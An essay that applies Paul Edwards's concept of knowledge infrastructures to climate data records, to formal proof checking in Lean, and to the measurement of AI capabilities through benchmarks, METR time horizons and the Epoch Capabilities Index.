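# Paul Edwards's knowledge infrastructures as a model for the scientific assessment of AI

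## What Edwards means by a knowledge infrastructure

The American historian Paul N. Edwards used the term "knowledge infrastructure" for the lasting arrangement of people, equipment and organisations that a society needs to know something and to go on knowing it. He developed the idea while studying how anyone knows that the world is warming. People can feel the weather in one place on one day, but nobody experiences a global climate. A global average temperature for 1900 exists only because many observers wrote down readings and other people, often much later, collected, corrected and combined them. *A Vast Machine* (Edwards, 2010) tells the history of that work.

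Edwards taught at the University of Michigan for almost twenty years before moving to Stanford, and later took part in the work the book describes. From 2018 to 2021, according to Stanford's *Paul Edwards* page, Edwards was one of 234 lead authors of the physical-science volume in the sixth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). No social scientist had held that role in the physical-science group before, according to *Paul N. Edwards appointed as a lead author for the Sixth Assessment*, a notice from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. The IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Every five to seven years its authors review what others have published on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, and governments use the results in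 treaty negotiations.

Governments now want to know what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the research. The IPCC is an obvious precedent for the panel. But Edwards's work on knowledge infrastructures concerns climate and information systems, so any implications for assessing AI are inferences that need supporting arguments.

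### The definition

Edwards defined knowledge infrastructures as "robust networks of people, artifacts, and institutions that generate ..." about nature or human society. Most of the words in that definition add something to its meaning, as the world weather system best illustrates.

The people include volunteers who read thermometers, forecasters, and the programmers who write weather models. The artifacts are thermometers, balloons, satellites, software and paper logbooks. The institutions are mainly national weather services, which can fund the same station for a century, and the international bodies that coordinate them. They form a network because no single owner holds all the parts. *Knowledge infrastructures for the Anthropocene* (Edwards, 2017) describes the members as largely independent groups with their own values, budgets and sense of time. For example, a forecaster needs tonight's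 pressure readings within the hour, while a climatologist wants a hundred years of temperatures from one unchanged spot. "Robust" means that the whole keeps working when a part fails, so tomorrow's forecast still comes out if a station closes or a satellite fails.

Observers and models generate the knowledge. Sharing it is difficult because people always collect weather data locally, and the data are not much use in that form, as Oreskes (2011) points out in *Models all the way down*, a review of Edwards's book. A reading from Nairobi helps a forecaster in Oslo only if it arrives in time and in a format the Norwegian computers accept. Maintaining knowledge is the least visible of the three activities, and probably the one that most separates an infrastructure from a research project. Somebody has to keep the old readings, along with notes on how observers took them, and rework the readings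 when instruments change. A team that publishes a dataset and then disbands has generated and shared knowledge but has not maintained it.

The word "specific" means that each infrastructure produces knowledge about a limited subject. The weather system produces knowledge of the atmosphere, but a country needs other observers and records to learn about unemployment. Edwards also cites national censuses and the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, as infrastructures that work well.

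### Monitoring, modelling and memory

In the 2017 article, Edwards names three functions that many scientific knowledge infrastructures share. These infrastructures monitor the things people care about, model complex systems to find and test causes, and keep a memory in the form of records good enough to show change over time. The same three functions already appear in the introduction to *A Vast Machine*.

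The response to ozone damage, one of Edwards's success stories, involved all three. Chemists raised the alarm by modelling how chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A worldwide monitoring network then detected the hole over Antarctica. Scientists could recognise the hole, a drop in ozone below earlier levels, only because they had readings from previous years. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which banned many of the chemicals.

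Memory depends on what Edwards calls metadata, which is information about where, when and how someone took a measurement. Instruments and practices change over the decades, so a scientist who wants to join old readings to new ones has to know what changed. The metadata is often incomplete, and when someone recovers more of it, the best estimate of the past climate changes, so a climate record is never quite finished.

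A monitoring network can also be useful for purposes it wasn't built for. In the 1950s scientists tracked fallout from nuclear tests around the world, and their findings helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The same measurements unexpectedly provided information about how air circulates and how carbon moves through the environment.

### Networks, gateways and what was there before

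Edwards prefers "network" to "system" because of how infrastructures have evolved. National weather services developed in the nineteenth century as separate systems, each with its own stations and methods. They soon linked their reporting through loose international networks. In the early 1960s governments created the World Weather Watch, which joined many systems and networks into one web for observing, telecommunication, data processing and forecasting. Edwards sees the same progression from systems to networks to webs in most large infrastructures.

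A gateway joins separate systems. It is a technology, standard or institution that lets them work together. The shipping container is a familiar example, since it lets ships, trains and lorries from unrelated companies carry the same load. In meteorology, the gateways included common codes for reports and agreed hours for taking readings. The International Meteorological Organization promoted such standards in the 1930s but, as Oreskes notes, had no power to enforce them. Countries did not formally link their reporting systems until the late 1940s, when 31 of them signed a convention to do so. A gateway requires fairly little change from each system. A national weather service that adopted the common code could keep its staff, stations and budget.

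Since the parts have different owners and histories, nobody can design the whole from above. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, who studied a computer system for biologists in the 1990s, listed the features of infrastructure, and three of them matter most here. New infrastructure grows on an installed base, as when companies laid optical fibre along old railway lines, and it inherits that base's strengths and weaknesses. It embodies standards, which let it plug into other tools. And people tend to notice it only when it breaks down. The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has measured carbon dioxide in the air for more than six decades, the longest such record anywhere. In April 2025, *Data under duress*, an editorial in Nature Climate Change, warned that the collection of these and other climate data was under threat and that some records had already stopped for a time.

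The claim about design needs a qualification. In a later article, Edwards describes the big knowledge infrastructures of the twentieth century as often purposeful and top-down, and the IPCC's approach as the high point of "quasi-centralized" observing and analysis. The two accounts are compatible because the planners designed the World Weather Watch as a layer on top of national services that already existed and stayed independent. A committee can design a gateway or a new layer, but not the installed base, and it usually cannot tell its owners what to do.

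A knowledge infrastructure is easy to confuse with a scientific paradigm, a large technical system, or a single institution or database. A paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, is a set of theories and model solutions that a research community takes for granted. An infrastructure can outlive a change of theory. Scientists now study man-made warming using logbook readings from 1880, though the observers who recorded them did not have warming in mind. Unlike a knowledge infrastructure, a large technical system, the term historians use for things like an electricity grid, usually has a builder or operator who controls all of it, and it produces power or transport. A knowledge infrastructure is also bigger than any institution or database within it. Edwards calls the IPCC's assessment process the most visible layer of the climate knowledge infrastructure, and most of the layers underneath are far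 older than the IPCC.

### Is an established fact a true one?

Edwards writes in *A Vast Machine* that "an established fact is one supported by an infrastructure". The claim can sound obvious or alarming, depending on what "established" means. Two episodes from the history of the temperature record help clarify that meaning.

In 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, an amateur climatologist with no computer, used records from just 147 stations to show that the Earth's land surface had warmed over the previous fifty years. He suggested that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had caused much of the warming. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared his yearly figures with a modern land record that draws on more than 2,000 stations by 1935. The two series show very similar trends and vary closely together from year to year, with a correlation of 0.81. In the discussion printed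 with his paper, Callendar's contemporaries questioned the radiation physics and the carbon dioxide measurements. Scientists largely dismissed the role of carbon dioxide until they had better data, over the following two decades, on how the gas absorbs infrared radiation.

The warming was real in 1938 but not yet an established fact, if "established" means that other people can check a claim and have done so. Callendar still relied on an infrastructure, since the 147 records existed because observers had kept them up for decades. But an infrastructure can support one claim in a paper and not the next, and the evidence on infrared absorption, which Callendar needed for the second half of the argument, was weaker. The second half was also less secure on its merits. Callendar calculated that carbon dioxide should have warmed the world by about 0.03 °C per decade, while the thermometers showed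 0.06, and Hawkins and Jones think it likely that natural causes contributed to the difference.

The other episode went the opposite way. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, found an error in one of the most carefully maintained records in science. They estimated the average global temperature twice, once from land stations alone and once from sea temperatures alone. To do so, they trained a statistical method on climate simulations to infer the global average from patchy coverage, then applied it to the real readings. The two estimates agree closely except from about 1900 to 1930, when the ocean estimate is on average 0.26 °C colder. The gap is well outside the natural variation in 602 simulations, and evidence from natural archives of past temperature fits the land estimate better.

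A change in buckets probably explains the cold spell in the data. Sailors measured the temperature of water they had hauled on deck, and around the turn of the century ships switched from wooden buckets to canvas ones, which insulate poorly and let the water cool. Records of which ships used which buckets are often missing, so later scientists had to guess the size and timing of the correction. Standard datasets from Britain, Japan and the United States all contain the cold spell, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because they rely on much the same ships' records.

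This was an established fact by any ordinary test, and it was partly wrong. The error hardly affects total warming from the late nineteenth century to 2011–2020, which is 1.06 °C in the land version and 1.10 °C in the ocean version. But warming in the early twentieth century now looks slower. The correction also came from within the infrastructure. *A Dynamically Consistent ENsemble of Temperature at the Earth surface since 1850* describes a newer dataset that is already warmer than the standard ones from 1900 to 1940.

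Edwards's claim therefore holds up much better as an account of how facts come to be accepted, and why it is usually reasonable to accept them, than as a definition of truth. It cannot be a definition, because Callendar's warming was true before it had full support and the cold ocean was false despite having full support. Edwards's other statements fit this reading. The 2017 article takes a "pragmatic view" of knowledge as useful understanding of patterns and causes, expressed in a shared vocabulary and backed by data, and this description does not include the word "true". In the book, Edwards concedes that a future record might show no warming, but calls the chances "vanishingly small". He is also not saying that scientists make the facts up. Oreskes reads the book as saying that climate knowledge is literally constructed, as a machine is, from parts that people had to make and repair.

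Oreskes objects, however, that Edwards never asks how to tell more reliable climate records from less reliable ones if, as he argues, all of them have passed through models and corrections. In her view, the book therefore gives readers no firm reason to accept the scientists' conclusions. Her objection is about models, but it applies equally to infrastructure, because people can know that a claim has an infrastructure behind it without knowing how good that infrastructure is. The bucket episode suggests part of an answer. The error came to light because land stations and natural archives do not share the weaknesses of a ship's bucket. Support from several sources that could each go wrong in a different way is stronger than any amount of support from one. A loose network is more likely to contain such sources than a single system under one management.

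Climate scientists constantly re-examine how old numbers were produced, a habit Edwards calls infrastructural inversion. This habit carries a political risk. In *A Vast Machine*, a short online essay that shares the book's title, Edwards (2011) warned that opponents can present it as a lack of knowledge when it is part of how the knowledge is made.

### Authority and standards

In 2013, Edwards and a group of colleagues published *Knowledge Infrastructures*, the report of a workshop at Michigan. They quoted the definition from his 2010 book and built on it by discussing matters it does not cover.

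One was authority, and who gains or loses it when an infrastructure grows. In the weather system, poorer countries and remote regions have few stations, so the record is thinnest for the people who live there, and experts elsewhere fill the gaps by calculation. But outsiders sometimes contribute. Edwards describes amateurs who surveyed the siting of weather stations and audited climate data on their own websites, some to help and some to score political points. Mainstream scientists checked and adopted the amateurs' most significant results, though the scientists still decided which results those were.

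The workshop report also stressed a conflict between fixed standards and the need for change. Standards are useful because they stay the same, but what people need to know changes. For example, when a weather service replaces outdated thermometers, it gets better readings but loses the consistency of its record. The usual remedy is to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while and note the date of the change. This takes money and patience, and it mostly benefits scientists who will want the data decades later.

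## How climate models make climate data, and what AI adds to science

Edwards divides the work behind a global climate record into two tasks. The first, which he calls "making global data", is collecting readings from all over the planet. The second, "making data global", is turning those readings into figures that scientists can compare, even though they come from different instruments, decades and national practices.

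Weather services sent their readings by telegraph, shortwave radio, fax and post, a system that Edwards, writing for the online magazine Rorotoko, calls a "colossal kluge". Moving data this way took time, energy and attention, as did later chores such as copying punch cards onto magnetic tape. *Friction* (Edwards, 2010), the abstract of a lecture, calls these demands data friction. Metadata also creates friction, because the people who must record it usually find it a burden on top of their real work. Libraries routinely threw out old manuals of the World Meteorological Organization when new ones arrived, and even the organisation's own library in Geneva no longer holds some of them. Scientists later wanted the old manuals, and recovered copies of one, Publication 47, have helped them reconstruct weather records from ships.

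### Correcting a station that moved

Suppose an observer kept a thermometer in a town centre until 1950 and then moved it to an airfield outside the town. The station's yearly average drops by 0.8 °C after the move, while the averages at five nearby stations hardly change. A researcher can find the move in the station's history, compare the station with its neighbours before and after, and conclude that the town was about 0.8 °C warmer than the airfield. Without that history, the drop would look like a sudden local cooling. Subtracting 0.8 °C from every reading before 1950 removes the drop. It also makes the recorded past colder and the warming trend steeper, which looks suspicious to anyone who doesn't know about the move. The same procedure applies when a station gets a new thermometer, and the correction may raise or lower the earlier readings.

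Often nobody recorded that a weather station had moved, so only a comparison with neighbouring stations can reveal it. Edwards calls this kind of investigation infrastructural inversion, a term he took from Geoffrey Bowker.

Many stations need such treatment. Edwards reports in *A Vast Machine* that only about a quarter of the stations in the US cooperative network, which relies on volunteer observers, met the standard for long-term climate records. A reading can be good enough for farming or a local forecast but not for detecting a change of a tenth of a degree per decade.

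After the corrections, scientists convert each reading into an anomaly, which is its difference from the local average over a reference period. In *Climate Science*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2024) gives the example of a station whose readings of 24.4, 24.6 and 24.1 °C become +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. A thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high produces the same anomalies as a perfect one. Teams then average the anomalies within the boxes of a grid, so that a region crowded with stations doesn't dominate the global average. Some teams leave boxes without stations empty, and others estimate their values from the surrounding boxes.

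Each of these steps follows a rule that someone had to choose and defend. Edwards counts such rules as models, which is why he writes that "without models, there are no data".

### How data assimilation works

Weather forecasters fill the gaps between instruments with a simulation. A forecast centre runs a physics-based model forward a few hours from its latest estimate of the atmosphere. This gives a first guess of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a grid, including places without instruments. The centre then gathers instrument readings from around the hour of the guess. Some readings have to be converted before use, because most satellite instruments measure radiation at the top of the atmosphere, while the model uses temperatures and pressures. Software compares the readings with the first guess, rejects likely errors, and adjusts the guess towards the remaining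 readings. The corrected state, called an analysis, becomes the starting point for the next forecast.

How far the guess moves depends on how large the errors on each side usually are. In an invented example with one place and one variable, the forecast is 15.0 °C with an error variance of 1, and the observation is 17.0 °C with an error variance of 4. (The error variance is the average squared error.) The weight on the observation is the forecast's variance divided by the sum of the two:

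weight = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

analysis = 15.0 + 0.2 × (17.0 − 15.0) = 15.4 °C

The estimate moves only a fifth of the way toward the observation. The observation's error variance is as high as 4 because the reading has to represent a whole grid box, and the thermometer may stand in an unusually warm valley. If the two errors are unrelated and neither source is biased, the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, lower than that of either source alone. A more reliable observation, with an error variance of 0.25, would have a weight of 0.8 and give an estimate of 16.6 °C.

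In *A Vast Machine* (2010), Edwards wrote that about 10% of the data in global forecast models came from instruments and the rest from simulation. The simulated data still draw on observations. Today's simulated temperature over a stretch of the Pacific with no instruments depends partly on yesterday's satellite and balloon readings elsewhere, because the model carries that information forward. When the model and an instrument disagree, forecasters don't always trust the instrument, because it is sometimes faulty.

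### Reanalysis

Forecast centres' archived analyses make a poor climate record because the centres keep improving their models, and an improvement can produce a jump in the data that looks like a change in the climate. Reanalysis avoids this by running the old observations through one unchanged model. The best-known example is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which describes the atmosphere hour by hour from 1940 onwards.

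In 2010 Edwards considered reanalysis unreliable for measuring climate trends. Even if scientists use the same model for the whole record, the instruments that supplied the observations changed over time. For example, a model might run 1 °C too cold over a remote ocean, with no observations to correct it before satellites. Once a satellite supplies accurate readings and the reanalysis gives them a weight of 0.8, the error shrinks to 0.2 °C and the record shows 0.8 °C of false warming.

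Reanalysis has a better reputation now. Parker compares the global temperature curve from ERA5 with the curves that several teams have built from thermometer readings, and they agree closely. Many climate scientists call reanalyses "observations", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, though others object to the word. The close agreement is for global average temperature, which thermometers cover fairly well, and it doesn't guarantee that a reanalysis is accurate about rainfall or wind in a region with few instruments. Parker also points out that good error estimates are hard to produce for a reanalysis, and sometimes the producers give none.

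### Is the testing circular?

Scientists test climate models against data that other models helped to make, so it is reasonable to ask whether the tests are informative. This is mostly not a problem for the station record, because the rule that corrects for a station's move to an airfield contains no theory of greenhouse gases and gives climate simulations no advantage. The concern is more serious for reanalysis data, which are made using weather models, because climate models grew out of weather models and still resemble them. If both kinds of model treated clouds wrongly in the same way, the reanalysis could contain the error, and a climate model could match the data well by making the same error.

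One reply is that observations constrain a reanalysis, but this is true only where observations exist. In the worked example, the forecast had four-fifths of the weight, and it has all the weight at any point that no observation influences. The reply is therefore much stronger for Europe in recent decades than for the Southern Ocean in the 1940s.

Daily forecasting is a cleaner test, because Monday's forecast for Thursday is made before any of Thursday's readings exist, so those readings cannot have shaped it. Forecasters also repeat the test every day. But success over a few days is weak evidence that a model can predict slow changes in the oceans or ice. Climate modelers also adjust uncertain parameters to make their models fit twentieth-century observations, which is called tuning. Philosophers disagree about whether data used for tuning can also count as evidence for the model. A common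 view is that it cannot, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Werndl argue that the same data can properly be used for both in some circumstances. Even so, a model tuned to the past may perform differently in a warmer world.

Independent records are the best answer. The founders of Berkeley Earth, a non-governmental group, shared some of the contrarians' doubts about the standard temperature records. They collected many more station records, used a different statistical method, and found nearly the same warming. They also found no significant difference in the rate of warming between well-placed stations and those close to buildings and concrete. A separate project, the 20th Century Reanalysis, left out land thermometers. Its scientists supplied a model with air pressure, sea temperatures and information about things such as volcanic particles, and the model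 produced warming over land similar to what the thermometers show.

Parker uses an idea from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach to explain why these results matter. Agreement between studies adds support when the new study rules out another explanation for the earlier results. Faulty land thermometers can't explain warming that appears without their data, and a plot among climate scientists is a poor explanation for the findings of a group that started out doubting those scientists. The 20th Century Reanalysis isn't fully independent, though, because it used sea temperatures. Those have problems too, such as the cold error that Sippel and colleagues found in the early ocean record.

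Sometimes the data turn out to be wrong. In the early 1990s, satellites and weather balloons seemed to show no warming in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, although models predicted some. Researchers then found numerous faults in the satellite and balloon data, and newer estimates do show warming. Such corrections can be dangerous, because people who look for faults only in data they dislike will end up with agreement whatever the truth is. In this case the corrections didn't remove all the disagreement, and the observed trends still tend to be somewhat smaller than the simulated ones. Circularity is thus a weak objection to the finding that the world has warmed by about a degree. It is a stronger objection to detailed claims about regions with few observations, and to confidence in projections that rests only on a good fit with the past.

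### Shimmering and the 2009 emails

Edwards uses "shimmering" to describe how an unfinished climate record keeps changing. Historians similarly write new accounts of the French Revolution as documents turn up and people ask new questions. The versions of the temperature record differ slightly but stay close to a common trend, which Edwards gave in 2010 as about 0.75 °C of warming since 1900. If they had drifted apart with each revision, that would have been a reason to distrust all of them.

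In November 2009, less than a month after Edwards submitted the final proofs of *A Vast Machine*, someone released thousands of private emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which produces one of the main temperature records. Critics focused on a few passages and accused the scientists of manipulating data. The scientists had changed numbers, but correcting for things like a moved station requires this. Several independent investigations cleared them of fraud and misconduct, though some investigators found that they had not been open enough, especially when critics asked for station data. The affair significantly reduced public trust in climate science in some countries, according to surveys cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

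The complaint about openness was serious, because outsiders can tell an honest correction from a dishonest one only if they can see the original reading, the reason for the change and the method. Publishing all this also helps people who want to misuse it. Edwards worried in Rorotoko that blogs auditing climate data would make it harder for the public to tell experts from pretenders. But secrecy seems worse, because it leaves the public with only the scientists' word.

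### Weather models that learn from the record

Some newer weather models are neural networks that learn from a long archive how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of using the equations of physics. Eva-Maria Gillich recounts their development in a chapter of Merkle and Siegert's *Reckoning with Everything* (2025). Researchers began to look seriously at machine learning for forecasting in 2018, but it remained uncompetitive until 2022. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind then built models that rivalled the physics-based numerical models. DeepMind's GraphCast, released in November 2023, forecasts up to ten days ahead in less than a minute and was more accurate than the ECMWF's standard numerical model.

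DeepMind trained GraphCast on the ERA5 archive, so GraphCast learned about the atmosphere from decades of observations that a physics model had already combined and completed. It also needs a starting analysis of the current weather, which data assimilation supplies. Edwards's texts don't discuss these models, but one can fairly infer from them that learned forecasting is a new layer on an installed base. It also inherits the base's weaknesses. If ERA5 is too cold over some remote ocean, a network trained on it will learn to forecast temperatures that are too low there, and a test against ERA5 will count those forecasts as accurate. Only a comparison with instruments could expose the error. The circularity objection is stronger here than for climate models because the same dataset can be used for both training and testing.

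Gillich says that extreme weather and a changing climate are difficult for learned models because these models take their patterns from the past. Yet GraphCast can predict the development of a cyclone very accurately. Both can be true if the difficulty is mainly with events unlike anything in the archive, since the archive contains plenty of cyclones. Some researchers try to keep the networks within the laws of physics, for example by adding a penalty during training when a forecast violates one. But the training data still come from numerical models. If a weather service closed stations or abandoned its physics model because a network was cheaper, it would save money at first but then have less data to train the next network.

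### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians depend on one another's work too, and none of them can check all of it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents the proof assistant Lean as a remedy. A person or an AI system writes a proof as computer code, and a small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's creator, explains that anyone can also export a proof and check it with a separate program.

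On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's proof checker would have rejected a step that relied on it.

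So the checker can take over the most laborious part of a referee's work, the line-by-line search for invalid steps. It can do this even when people don't fully understand the proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged others to formalise it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. A valid proof remains valid, so a checked proof also doesn't shimmer like a temperature for 1910, which may change when someone finds another logbook.

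People still have to check what the code proves. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

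A committee of physicists found a subtler version of the problem when it reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of nuclear forces, exists as rigorous mathematics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, an omission that Lean cannot detect.

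The code also needs some checking. Xena recommends particular tests for AI-written Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically on the OpenAI papers. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in 2026, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. A second checker, written separately, is useful because one fault is unlikely to affect both. A reanalysis without land thermometers was useful in climate science for the same reason.

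None of these mathematicians and physicists refers to Edwards, but the parallel with climate records is close. A note matching theorems in the code to theorems in the paper is metadata, and without it a valid proof can mislead readers. Formal mathematics also has an installed base, a shared library of definitions and proofs on which later work builds. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists object to calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, and warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage". Edwards's account suggests one way that could happen. Once thousands of proofs use a clumsy definition, the mathematicians who maintain the library can replace it only if they find time to repair all of those proofs.

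## Measuring and forecasting AI

No tool can establish what an AI system can do in the way that a proof checker can establish that a proof is valid. Researchers and companies mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Edwards's three functions of monitoring, modelling and memory can be extended to AI. The field has plenty of monitoring, a few simple models, and a memory that is short but in one respect better than that of climate science.

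### Monitoring and metadata

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. In a weather network with the same pattern, most stations would report to only one country, and more than a third would close after one reading.

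The figures count each benchmark once, however many developers use it. A few tests, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), are widely reported, so readers can often compare leading models on at least one test. The study also leaves out the technical documents that accompany a release, where developers may report more results. Baack and colleagues also found that different companies present the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities, and they conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements.

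A widely used benchmark can also mislead when its results are reported without the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes its two test setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter.

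Even which model ranks first depends on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, eleven points ahead of Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter, which looks better than Fable's result, but only 49.8% without it.

People have already confused scores from the two setups. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its score of 99.9% circulated beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the 99.9% came from the adapter and the 7.8% from the standard setup, and that The Next Web, which published the article, had printed the same comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, so it was still far better at these games than the older model, but by about 55 points rather than 92.

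GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, 100% and 70.3%, are both correct. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much GPT-5.6 gained from keeping its reasoning. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize defends a single setup as the fair way to compare models. A customer choosing a product probably cares more about the 100%, and someone comparing suppliers about the 70.3%. Climate scientists face the same problem when a thermometer moves from a town to an airfield. Their practice suggests publishing both scores with their test conditions, and comparing only scores from the same conditions.

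### METR's time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark is not comparable to 60% on another. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to address this by expressing ability in human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and METR ignores how long the model itself takes.

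METR has to time people before it can rate machines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the current procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and for each one it typically times about four attempts by engineers. It then combines the times of the successful attempts into a kind of average, the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead. AI models attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

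ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If, for example, α is 6 and β is 1, the right-hand side is zero at 64 minutes, because log₂(64) is 6. The left-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the model's time horizon is 64 minutes. The model would complete about 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of tasks that take a little over four hours.

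In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some people compare METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa. Nguyen and Fithian object that the Keeling Curve shows a physical quantity, while METR's chart shows statistical estimates that depend on the choice of curve. They reanalysed METR's public data with a more flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than METR's did. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range are hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore has to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

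### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI compares models without timing any humans. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. The score p of a model on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

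Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks, A and B, and that model 1 scores 88% on A and 12% on B. By the formula, its capability is 2 units above A's difficulty and 2 units below B's, so B is 4 units harder than A. Model 2 scores 98% on A and 50% on B. Its score on B puts its capability level with B's difficulty, 2 units above model 1's capability, and its score on A gives nearly the same answer. The models are only 10 points apart on A but 38 points apart on B. Scores near the top of A are also a poor guide to capability, because one more point for model 2 on A would imply another 0.7 units of capability, compared with only 0.04 for one more point on B.

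AI models tested on different benchmarks can now be placed on a common scale by using other models tested on both. The scale could be called a gateway in Edwards's sense, since it connects separate benchmarks without requiring their owners to change anything. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitted formula gives an expected score for each remaining pair, much as a weather model estimates temperatures where there are no thermometers.

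The fit assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true. Some Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The approximation is still useful because, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average.

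It also treats a benchmark's difficulty as fixed. If the answers leak into training data, later models score higher and the fit treats the gain as greater capability. The scores were not all produced in the same way, since many came from outside sources with different test setups. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index takes each model's best score on each benchmark in any setting. On ARC-AGI-3, that rule would keep GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and drop the 70.3%.

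### Can researchers measure old models again?

Climate scientists can't remeasure the sea temperatures of 1900 with better instruments, but AI researchers can give an old model a new test if someone still has the model. METR did this for version 1.1 of its time horizons, published in January 2026, which used more tasks and different testing software (METR 2026). The estimates for older models went down, which made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones (METR 2026). METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists both versions and links to the code and raw data, so outsiders can see how the record has changed.

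Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can retest it years later, but outsiders can retest a closed model only while its developer offers access. In the dataset of Baack and colleagues, 104 of the 139 releases were open-weight or fully open source, and the other 35 were closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, so the history of the most capable systems is the easiest to lose. METR lacks the capacity to test every release, and it can fill the gaps later only if the models are still available.

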